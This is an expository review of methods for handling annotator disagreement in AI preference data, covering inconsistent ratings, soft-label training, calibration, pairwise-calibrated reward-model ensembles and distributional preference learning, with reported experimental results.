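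Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers paired very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The matching was looser in PluriHarms, so some paired prompts had real differences in meaning, but even among prompts judged to be equivalent, 17% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

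In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs were exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as "non-attitudes", meaning the annotator had no real preference. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified another 32% as preferences constructed on the spot, including ratings of 87 and 54 for the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

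The 57% covers only repeats already known to be inconsistent, so it isn't the share of all annotations that express no preference. The classification also relied partly on content, because an unstable rating counted as a non-attitude if the exchange seemed to offer nothing to have a preference about. And because these are ratings of single items, someone can rate everything 20 points lower on a bad day and still prefer the same response in a comparison.

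Their evidence that inconsistency affects the outcome is harder to dismiss. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This inconsistency tends to shift ratings in one direction, whereas ordinary random error would mostly cancel out. Part of the link may arise because a person who gives nearly everything a high rating has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

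*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which fifty participants chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had picked a good explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", even though it had factual errors. The experiment shows that people can defend a choice they didn't make, but not that they would choose differently if they saw both responses again.

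The other challenge concerns the form that annotators fill in. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. When judging a prompt's three responses, participants accepted more than one 70% of the time. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses each had majority approval.

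Chua and colleagues open with the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. If people have to choose one, the vote may split even though most of them would accept both. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can produce a winner and make people seem divided when there was little conflict.

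The study is too small to show how common this is, and the 79% mostly reflects how readily the participants accepted responses. They approved 65% of all the responses they saw. If each approval had been independent with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. Someone can also find both dates acceptable and still firmly prefer one, so these figures don't estimate α. But they do suggest asking people who voted against a response whether they would mind receiving it, which comparisons leave out.

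### Instability as a matter of degree

If an annotator chooses A over B three quarters of the time, she may have no stable preference, or she may have a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the second reading for many constructed preferences, and agree that training on such votes can be defensible. They place annotations on a spectrum from no signal to a strong one. But they object to treating every inconsistency as a weak preference, because some people have no view, and others respond to features a reward model shouldn't learn, such as wording or the order of the answers.

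The measure of persistent disagreement allows for degrees, since m(z) can take any value between −1 and 1. If the members of two equal camps choose their own side 75% of the time, two people from this population disagree 50% of the time, and one person asked twice contradicts herself 37.5% of the time. This gives a τ of 0.25, which means that persistent disagreement accounts for only a quarter of the split.

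However, τ would also be 0.25 if a quarter of the population held completely firm views, evenly divided, and everyone else answered at random. A developer might want to personalise answers for that firm quarter and ignore the rest. Asking each person twice can't distinguish this population from the one with two lukewarm camps. Asking four times could in principle, but 34% of this population would give the same answer every time, compared with 32% of the other, so the test would need thousands of participants.

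An answer that stays the same when a question is repeated can also weaken when the person learns that others disagree. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether someone was wrong not to tell a partner about being a millionaire. Participants judged each dilemma twice in one session. In the control group, only 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the verdict changed or the person became less confident. Among people who learned between the two judgments how Reddit users had divided on the dilemma, 15.9% did. Memory of the first answer partly explains the low figure for the control group, but the difference between the groups shows the effect of learning that others disagree.

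Most preference datasets lack the information needed to make any of these distinctions. *Consistency is Key* (2025) found that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and that researchers in the field rarely report such figures. A developer with an existing dataset usually has the vote share at best.

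## Soft labels, or training on vote shares

The vote share is the best record of disagreement in most preference datasets, and soft-label training is the simplest way to use it. The developer keeps the usual loss but replaces the hard label with the vote share. The table compares the loss under each label for the necklace answers, where three of four annotators preferred A.

| Margin | Predicted share for A | Loss with a hard label | Loss with a soft label |
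|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 1.50 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but the soft-label loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10. The loss there is still 0.56, because no single prediction can match all four annotators' votes. This remaining loss is the entropy of the vote, which measures how divided the vote is and ranges from 0 when it is unanimous to 0.69 when it is evenly split.

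Soft labels need a rule for counting ties. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A, one tie and one vote for B gave a soft label of 0.625. They then discarded every pair with a label of exactly 0.5, so their models never trained on the most evenly divided pairs.

A model can learn vote shares from individual votes. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew one vote at random for each item at the start of each pass through the data, and proved that the expected loss is the same as with soft labels. They tested both methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that about 50 people each sorted into ten categories. With all the votes available, the methods did equally well. With only 5 to 50 sampled votes per photograph, networks trained on single votes matched the full set of votes slightly better, perhaps because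 a share calculated from a few votes is a rough estimate and the extra randomness keeps the network from fitting it too closely. They ran each setting only five times.

### Label smoothing

An older technique, label smoothing, also replaces hard labels with fractions, but the fractions do not depend on the votes. It moves a fixed amount of probability from the winning label to the others. If that amount is 0.1, the target for a preference pair is 0.9 and the best margin is 2.20, whether the vote was 4 to 0 or 3 to 1. This reduces overconfidence in general but gives the model no information about which pairs divided people.

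On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured how closely each model's uncertainty about a photograph followed the annotators' disagreement about it. The rank correlation was 0.39 for models trained with soft labels, 0.29 with majority labels and 0.21 with label smoothing, so smoothing did worse than plain majority labels.

### The case for soft labels

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct training target rather than a noisy estimate of one true label. They compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels on three datasets. An existing network turned each text or image into a list of numbers, and they trained only a small classifier on top, repeating the comparison with ten random seeds. Their main measure, KL divergence, is 0 when the predictions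 match the votes exactly and grows as they differ more.

| Task | Items | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority to soft | KL divergence, majority to soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3,113 | 100 | 51.8% to 55.3% | 0.367 to 0.319 |
| How polite is this text? | 3,700 | 6.7 | 52.0% to 52.0% | 0.430 to 0.361 |
| What does this photograph show? | 1,103 | 50 | 78.5% to 78.1% | 0.596 to 0.406 |

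Soft labels improved the match on every task, and accuracy either rose or stayed about the same. The paper's headline figure is an average KL reduction of 32%, but in the results above, only the photographs show a 32% reduction, and the average is about 20%. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement also rose, from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence task and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs, but these correlations still leave most of the variation in disagreement unexplained.

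It is harder to accept the argument that vote shares are the correct target for every dataset. A vote share reflects annotators' mistakes and random guesses as well as their opinions, so a model that matches it perfectly also reproduces the mistakes and guesses.

### Adjusting a finished model instead

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* examines how much of this gain requires soft labels. Its main dataset has 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated for severity by five crowdworkers. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their labels, one on majority labels and one on vote shares. They then adjusted the outputs of the majority-trained model in steps, without retraining it.

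The table gives the Brier score, the squared difference between predicted and actual vote shares. Even someone who knew how every possible annotator would vote couldn't predict a sample of five exactly, so the best achievable score is about 0.069. The last column shows how much of the distance to that limit each step covers.

| Model | Brier score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
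| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With a richer adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| With a 12-number adjustment, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on vote shares, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

Temperature scaling produced most of the improvement without using any vote shares. The model trained on vote shares without a later adjustment scored 0.155, worse than the model trained on majority labels and then adjusted. The 12-number adjustment worked about as well when the researchers fitted it to a single vote per comment, because the fit uses the whole dataset at once.

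They repeated the comparison on two more datasets. For detecting irony, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap, and training on vote shares raised this to 67%. For rating abuse of chatbots, the figures were 27% and 32%, so most of the gap remained with either method. The 12-number adjustment added nothing to temperature scaling on either dataset.

Another of their baselines used a fixed rule to spread some probability from the majority's rating to the neighbouring ratings, so that a comment rated "mild" also counted as partly "moderate". It used no information about the actual split, yet it scored 0.167, close to the 0.155 from training on the real votes. Most of the benefit of soft labels on this dataset apparently came from less extreme predictions, and little from knowing which comments had divided people.

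Neither method made the model good at finding those comments. The correlation between confidence and disagreement was almost equally weak for the model trained on majority labels and the one trained on vote shares (0.116 and 0.117). Using uncertainty to identify contested comments gave an AUROC of only 0.54, and adjustment barely helped. These results are weaker than those of Singh and colleagues, perhaps partly because five votes measure disagreement less precisely than 50 or 100.

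### What carries over to reward models

All of these experiments used classifiers, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to classification. A classifier can give every item its own probabilities, whereas a reward model has to derive its prediction for a pair from the difference between two scores.

The most direct evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who trained Bradley-Terry models on soft and majority labels. When they trained on MultiPref and tested on PPE-P, soft labels improved the Brier score at every model size, from 0.288 to 0.248 with 1 billion parameters and from 0.275 to 0.234 with 8 billion. A model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25, so the majority-trained models did worse than that and the soft-label models only slightly better. When trained on HelpSteer2, the smallest model scored 0.241 with either kind of label.

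The effect on accuracy was inconsistent. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the smallest model trained on MultiPref picked the right response 45% of the time with soft labels and 59% with majority labels. The largest model scored 73% with soft labels and 69% with majority labels. Both benchmarks have one correct response per pair, so they don't measure whether the predictions match a vote share. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on majority labels with temperature scaling, which *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* suggests would have been the hardest baseline to beat.

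Soft labels can make a reward model less overconfident, but there is little evidence that they help it recognise contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained models on every vote, which gives the same expected loss as training on soft labels, and these models were no better than chance at recognising contested pairs.

### Learning a vote share from single votes

A dataset with one vote per pair has no vote shares to train on, but a model can still learn to predict them if the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the lowest average loss.

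Suppose 75% of people prefer A and the model predicts a share of p. Under the Brier rule, it pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if a randomly chosen annotator votes for A and p² if she votes for B. The average penalty is

0.75(1 − p)² + 0.25p² = (p − 0.75)² + 0.19,

which is lowest at p = 0.75. The plain distance between prediction and vote doesn't have this property. Its average is 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the model would learn to predict a unanimous vote for A. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is a proper scoring rule too. If each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, standard training already aims at the vote share. Still, one vote says almost nothing about the split on its own pair, so the model has to learn the split from many similar pairs.

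Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, applied this idea to language model judges that compare two responses and output the probability that one is better. Their reinforcement learning method gives the judge a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty, or zero if its answer contains no readable probability. They prove that the judge with the highest expected reward always outputs the true vote share.

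They also compared two ways to use 50,000 votes. The first collected ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and trained the judge to write the resulting share. The second collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts and used the Brier reward. The table shows the mean squared error on 1,000 test prompts with ten votes each.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
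| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Ten votes per prompt, soft labels | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| One vote per prompt, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Training on single votes across more prompts worked best, but the training method also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the votes. Temperature scaling was again a strong baseline and beat soft labels on one of the two models. Even the best judge was off by about 28 percentage points (the square root of 0.076), and the randomness of ten-vote samples accounts for at most a third of its squared error.

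The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting out randomly chosen personas. A later section discusses whether such votes can replace human ones. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on human data, where the Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the judge can often pick the majority's answer, but not that it can predict how people split.

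*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) shows that graded answers from individual annotators are valid soft labels for training if they average out to the share of people who prefer A, which is a demanding condition. Suppose three people slightly prefer A and each give it 0.6, while a fourth strongly prefers B and gives A 0. The average is 0.45, although 75% of them prefer A.

### A dispute that a single score cannot fit

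Even with perfect vote shares, the Bradley-Terry model can represent a split between raters only as a smaller margin between the two responses' scores, so it still can't distinguish a dispute from a tie. When a third response is added, it can also get the vote shares wrong.

For the question about physically disciplining a pet, response A lists acceptable methods, response B says there are none, and response C is a badly written copy of A. Half the annotators rank them A, C, B, and the other half rank them B, A, C. The votes split evenly between A and B and between C and B, but everyone prefers A to C. To fit both even splits, the model would have to give all three responses the same score, but then it would predict a tie between A and C. Soft-label training on all three pairs gives scores of about 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, although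 people are evenly divided, and that A beats C only 82% of the time, although everyone prefers A.

Two reward models together could fit these votes exactly. If one ranks the responses A, C, B and the other ranks them B, A, C, both rank A above C and they disagree on the other two pairs, as the annotators do.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, developed this idea into a training target. They use an ensemble of k reward models with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. Each reward model counts as a vote for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble's vote share for A against B is

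Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)],

where r_j is the score from model j and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this share and the true human share is at most ε, averaged over prompts and over pairs of responses from the original assistant. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

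Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is hard even in a simple case, with one prompt, m responses and a developer who knows the exact vote share for every pair. A perfect ensemble always exists with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, or 46 for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP. The hard part is deciding whether any group of people with consistent rankings could have produced a given table of vote shares. For example, no such group could unanimously prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A fast test for this would also give a fast way to order the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards, which is a known hard problem.

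An approximately calibrated ensemble can be small. Suppose a developer could pick k annotators at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward model. If a share p of the population prefers A, the variance of the ensemble's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all possible draws is then at most 1/(4k), and at least one draw has an error no larger than the average. So some ensemble with 1/(4ε) members, rounded up, is ε-calibrated, however many annotators and prompts there are. Twenty-five members are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, and eight for 18 points. The proof shows only that such an ensemble exists, because nobody has access to an annotator's complete preferences.

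A calibrated ensemble might still contain a reward model with views that almost nobody holds. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme outliers with a limited loss of calibration. For β of at least 2, they count a model as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator exceeds β times the best possible reward model's rate plus a term that depends on ε. These outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight.

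The guarantee is weak when people are divided. On MultiPref, the average majority is only 63%, so even the best reward model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. At β = 3, a model would have to disagree more than 111% of the time to count as an outlier, which is impossible. At β = 2, the theorem allows outliers to hold all the weight.

### Training the ensemble in stages

In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model at a time:

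1. Train the first model on vote shares, using squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current vote share from the human one to get the remaining error.
3. Train a new model, from the same starting network, to predict that error.
4. Add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights, then return to step 2.

On the necklace pair, 75% of the annotators prefer A. If the first model prefers A, the ensemble's share for A is 100%, which leaves an error of −0.25. Training then pushes the second model's output toward its minimum of 0, which means preferring B. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the two models match the human vote. However, the same weights have to apply to every pair, and the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best ensemble.

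Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight models based on Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models were better calibrated than any single model that picks one response for each prompt could be. The gains levelled off at about six models.

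That baseline is fairly easy to beat. A model that always backs the majority counts as predicting 100%, so it has a squared error of 0.0625 on every 3 to 1 vote. An ordinary reward model trained on soft labels can predict 75% and have no error on those votes. The experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than a single soft-label model.

The baseline makes more sense for the assistant than for the reward model. Under a weak drift penalty, an assistant trained on one reward model gives the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even after a close vote. If developers train a separate assistant on each reward model in an ensemble, one of those assistants still gives the minority's answer.

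The researchers also checked that the members weren't copies of each other by having each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings clearly differed, and were most similar on the Reddit data. Different rankings don't necessarily reflect different human views, though, since imperfectly trained models also disagree.

### Why the members are not groups of people

Anonymous votes can't establish that each reward model in an ensemble represents a real group. Suppose half of a population ranks three summaries, from best to worst, as short, medium, long, and the other half ranks them long, medium, short. Every pair splits 50 to 50. The votes would be the same if half ranked them medium, short, long and the other half long, short, medium. The medium summary is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second. An ensemble that reproduced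 either population would correctly predict the vote shares in both, so it would be perfectly calibrated for both.

Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise votes can't identify hidden types of annotator and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Asking people for their favourite summary would resolve the ambiguity in the example above.

The same problem arises across prompts. If people split evenly on pet discipline and on gun control, we can't tell from the vote shares whether people who agree on one also agree on the other. A member of the ensemble could therefore combine two opinions that no real person holds together. Even if people answered at random, the ensemble would still need members on both sides to match the votes. Halpern and colleagues accept that they can't recover the true groups, so they aim for any ensemble that matches the votes. They argue that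 fixed groups are a poor model anyway, because preferences change with context and people with the same recorded traits often disagree.

### Three ways to use an ensemble

A developer who trains a separate assistant on each reward model can combine the assistants in three ways. The system can collect an answer from every assistant and either present the answers side by side or merge them into one statement. It can pick the assistant that best fits a preference the user has stated. Or it can choose an assistant at random, in proportion to the weights, so that the mix of answers over many conversations reflects the mix of opinions.

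For the question about disciplining a pet, the first method would give everyone both views. The second would give each user the view they asked for, provided one of the assistants consistently expresses it. The third would give each answer to half the users regardless of what they wanted, so it would suit requests for stories or metaphors better. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

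A developer could tell from an evenly split ensemble that people had voted both ways, but not whether they cared about the difference. A calibrated ensemble would split as evenly on the two necklace answers that differed by one comma as on the answers about pet discipline. The members' margins might distinguish the two cases, since they could be close to zero for the comma and large in opposite directions for pet discipline. But pairwise calibration counts only which response each member scores higher, so it doesn't constrain the size of those margins.

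## Distributional preference learning

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so it can express a split vote only as a small margin. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the model outputs a distribution of scores for each response. A response that everyone finds adequate should get a narrow distribution, and one that some people value highly and others reject should get a wide one. The pair of necklace answers that differ by a comma and the pair of opposing answers about pet discipline could then both have a predicted vote of 50% but very different spreads.

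The spread of a response's score distribution represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it should stay wide for a divisive response even with unlimited votes.

### Two forms of the model

The mean-and-variance model has two outputs for each response a: a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which measures the spread. It treats the response's score as a random draw from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and the response with the higher draw wins the vote. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, whose variance is the sum of the two variances. The predicted vote is therefore

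P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The loss for a vote in favour of a is −log of this probability. Φ has nearly the same shape as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the main change is that the difference in scores now gets divided by a combined spread.

The categorical model uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores, u₁ to uₙ, and outputs a probability for each. Its loss for a vote in favour of a is

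loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 if uᵢ is smaller. Suppose the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2. If a has a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 2, and b always scores 1, then a wins half the time. The categorical model can represent two camps as two separate peaks, whereas a bell curve has to cover both with one wide hump.

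Both models have to infer a response's spread from how it does against many others, because they never observe the spread directly. A wide spread pulls a response's win rate towards 50% against every opponent. Suppose a response has a mean of 0 and faces two opponents with means of 1 and −1, each with a spread of 0.2. If the response's own spread is also 0.2, it almost always loses to the first opponent and beats the second. If its spread is 3, it beats the first 37% of the time and the second 63% of the time.

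Careless voting also widens the distributions that a distributional preference learning (DPL) model learns. If annotators guess whenever a response is long and technical, the model will learn wide distributions for those responses. It can't distinguish firm disagreement between groups from random answers, because anonymous votes don't contain that information.

### Choosing cautiously

Suppose response A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 3, and response B has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.2. The combined spread is √(9 + 0.04), or 3.01, so the predicted share of votes for A is Φ(0.33), or 63%. A Bradley-Terry model would fit this share with a margin of 0.53 and rank A first.

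A DPL model lets a cautious rule compare the responses at a low percentile of their distributions instead of at the mean. The 1st percentile of a bell curve lies 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, which is 1 − 6.98 = −5.98 for A and 0 − 0.47 = −0.47 for B. The rule picks B, even though A has the higher mean, because A's bad outcomes are much worse.

The result depends heavily on the choice of percentile. In this example, B wins at any percentile below the 36th. At the 1st percentile, A's mean would have to exceed 6.5 for A to win, and by then A would be getting 98% of the votes. A percentile this low gives the most dissatisfied people something close to a veto. That may be right for instructions that could injure someone, but it could also let a few people's objections block an accurate account of evolution.

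With a bell curve, the rule can work against the people it might seem to protect. In the college-aid example, mentioning the grant is worth 10 to a fifth of the customers and 0 to the rest, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 4. Leaving it out has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The 1st percentiles of the fitted bell curves are −7.3 and −0.1, so a cautious rule picks the answer without the grant. Yet neither answer is worth less than 0 to anyone. The bell curve is symmetric, so a large benefit for a few people implies an equally large harm that nobody experiences. A categorical model with the right probabilities would put the 1st percentile at 0 for both answers.

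### The first experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried DPL in the simulation they had used for Borda count, in which people disagree only about responses numbered 0.8 or higher. The DPL models correctly gave those responses wide distributions. This was an easy test because a single number described each response and a sharp line separated the agreed responses from the divisive ones.

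They then turned to the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, they borrowed a statistic from regression, the explained variance:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

Var[μ(a)] is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance within a response's score distribution. If every distribution were a single point, r² would be 1. For responses A and B above, the means have a variance of 0.25 and the average variance within a response is 4.52, so r² is 0.05, and nearly all the variation in scores would come from something other than which response was scored.

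The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 on the two merged. The categorical model's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Merging lowered r² for both models, although neither had information about which criterion each vote was based on. The absolute values mean little, since the two models give 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness data.

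The last experiment measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response higher than the safe response it was paired with. It also measured how often the models agreed with workers' choices on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
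| Ordinary | Merged | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Merged | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1st percentile | Merged | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Merged | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | Merged | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The main result, the fall from 25.1% to 13.4%, comes entirely from the cautious rule of ranking responses by their 1st percentile, since the DPL models did worse than the ordinary model when ranked by their means. A harmful response that complies with a request tends to be preferred on helpfulness but not on harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and the cautious rule penalises it. The rule also reduced helpfulness accuracy by about two points compared with the ordinary model.

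The hidden context in this experiment was the choice between two labelling criteria, not a moral dispute, since the same person could call a response both helpful and harmful. The developer also knew which half of the data each comparison came from, and could have trained two reward models and combined them openly. DPL is more useful where nobody recorded the context, for instance because annotators read the same instructions differently, but this experiment did not test whether it works there.

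### Annotators who really disagree

Zhang and colleagues ran that harder test on DPL. They trained mean-and-variance models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and checked whether the models could identify pairs on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. With the original loss, the AUROC was 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, compared with just under 0.5 for single-score models. They then changed the training in two ways.

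The original loss uses only the winner of each vote, so it ignores ties and treats a slight preference like a significant one. The revised model predicts the share of annotators who chose each label. It divides the distribution of the difference between the two scores into regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares.

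The other change concerns the assumption that the two scores are independent. Suppose annotators differ widely in how much they like long answers, and both answers are long. Each score might have a spread of 3, but the scores rise and fall together, because someone who dislikes one answer also dislikes the other. Suppose also that the means are equal and a difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie. Independent scores would then tie 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, the spread of the difference falls from 4.24 to 0.42, and the predicted share of ties rises to 76%. A model that assumes independence could fit a vote with many ties only by making both spreads small, even if both answers divide people.

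With a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference becomes

σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b).

Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant of 0, 0.5 or 1 that they chose on development data. They used this value of ρ only in training, since a new pair has no tie votes. This is a rough fix because a share of ties can't be negative, but the true correlation can be. In the pet-discipline example, it is negative because the people who like one answer dislike the other.

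To detect disagreement, they calculated

|μ(a) − μ(b)| − λ(σ(a) + σ(b))

and treated low values as a sign of a divided pair. They tuned λ on 500 development pairs, so the method needs at least some pairs that several people have judged.

HelpSteer2 also allowed a simpler approach, because its annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the distribution of those ratings. They ranked responses by average predicted rating and measured divisiveness by the joint probability of the ratings 1 and 5.

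| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy here is the share of individual votes that a model predicts correctly, and single-score models reached 65% to 68%. The AUROC figures have standard errors of about 0.04, so the revised model on MultiPref and the rating classifier are clearly better than guessing. The two mean-and-variance models scored 0.573 and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, a difference that could easily be chance.

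The original loss may be better than it looks in this table. Its 53% accuracy is close to chance, and neither Siththaranjan and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues, who trained a similar model on vote shares, saw accuracy this low. Something may have gone wrong in this training run. The revised models needed several adjustments to train stably, including a minimum spread of 0.1.

Even 0.648 is a modest result. If the detector's values for divided and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the agreed pairs would catch about 23% of the divided ones. In HelpSteer2's test set, which had 69 strongly divided pairs and 298 agreed ones, it would flag about 16 divided pairs and 30 agreed ones. That is accurate enough to draw up a list for people to check, but not to decide automatically which questions are contested.

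Zhang and colleagues made such a list by searching WildBench for divisive prompts. They ran the rating classifier on five leading chatbots' responses to each prompt and ranked the prompts by average divisiveness score. The top 50 included eight underspecified prompts, as well as the splits over refusals described earlier. It's hard to know how much the ranking helped without a similar count for randomly chosen prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use a language model as judge, or scoring them separately. Scoring them separately seems the better option, since a benchmark without them would no longer show how chatbots handle contested requests.

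### What comparisons leave undetermined

The predicted vote in the mean-and-variance model depends only on a ratio, so multiplying every mean and every spread by 10 leaves the prediction unchanged. Adding a constant to every mean also changes nothing. Fang and colleagues state as a proposition that comparisons alone can't identify the means and spreads, however many votes there are. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant still has no effect, but changing the scale does, because the model fixes the amount of noise in advance.

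The scale matters because it distinguishes a dispute from indifference. The table shows responses A and B from above, first with their original means and spreads and then with all of them divided by 10. The cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.5 in both versions.

| | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 43% | 13% | 13% | 11% | 20% |
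| One tenth of the scale | 0% | 9% | 89% | 2% | 0% |

If annotators had to choose, A would get 63% of the votes in both cases, even though many people feel strongly and disagree in the first and hardly anyone sees a difference in the second. Graded labels can distinguish these cases and so help determine the scale, which may be partly why the revised models did better. This works only if annotators roughly agree on what "slightly" means, and it determines the spread of the difference between two responses, not the spread of each one.

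Because people compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own unknown scale. An unknown scale shared by all prompts would be tolerable, since it wouldn't change r² or which response the cautious rule picks. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out the problem for a Bradley-Terry model in which the amount of noise varies by prompt. Multiplying the scores and the noise for one prompt by the same factor leaves all the votes on that prompt unchanged. A developer looking for contested questions wants to know whether the spreads on one prompt are wider than those on another, and comparisons can't establish this.

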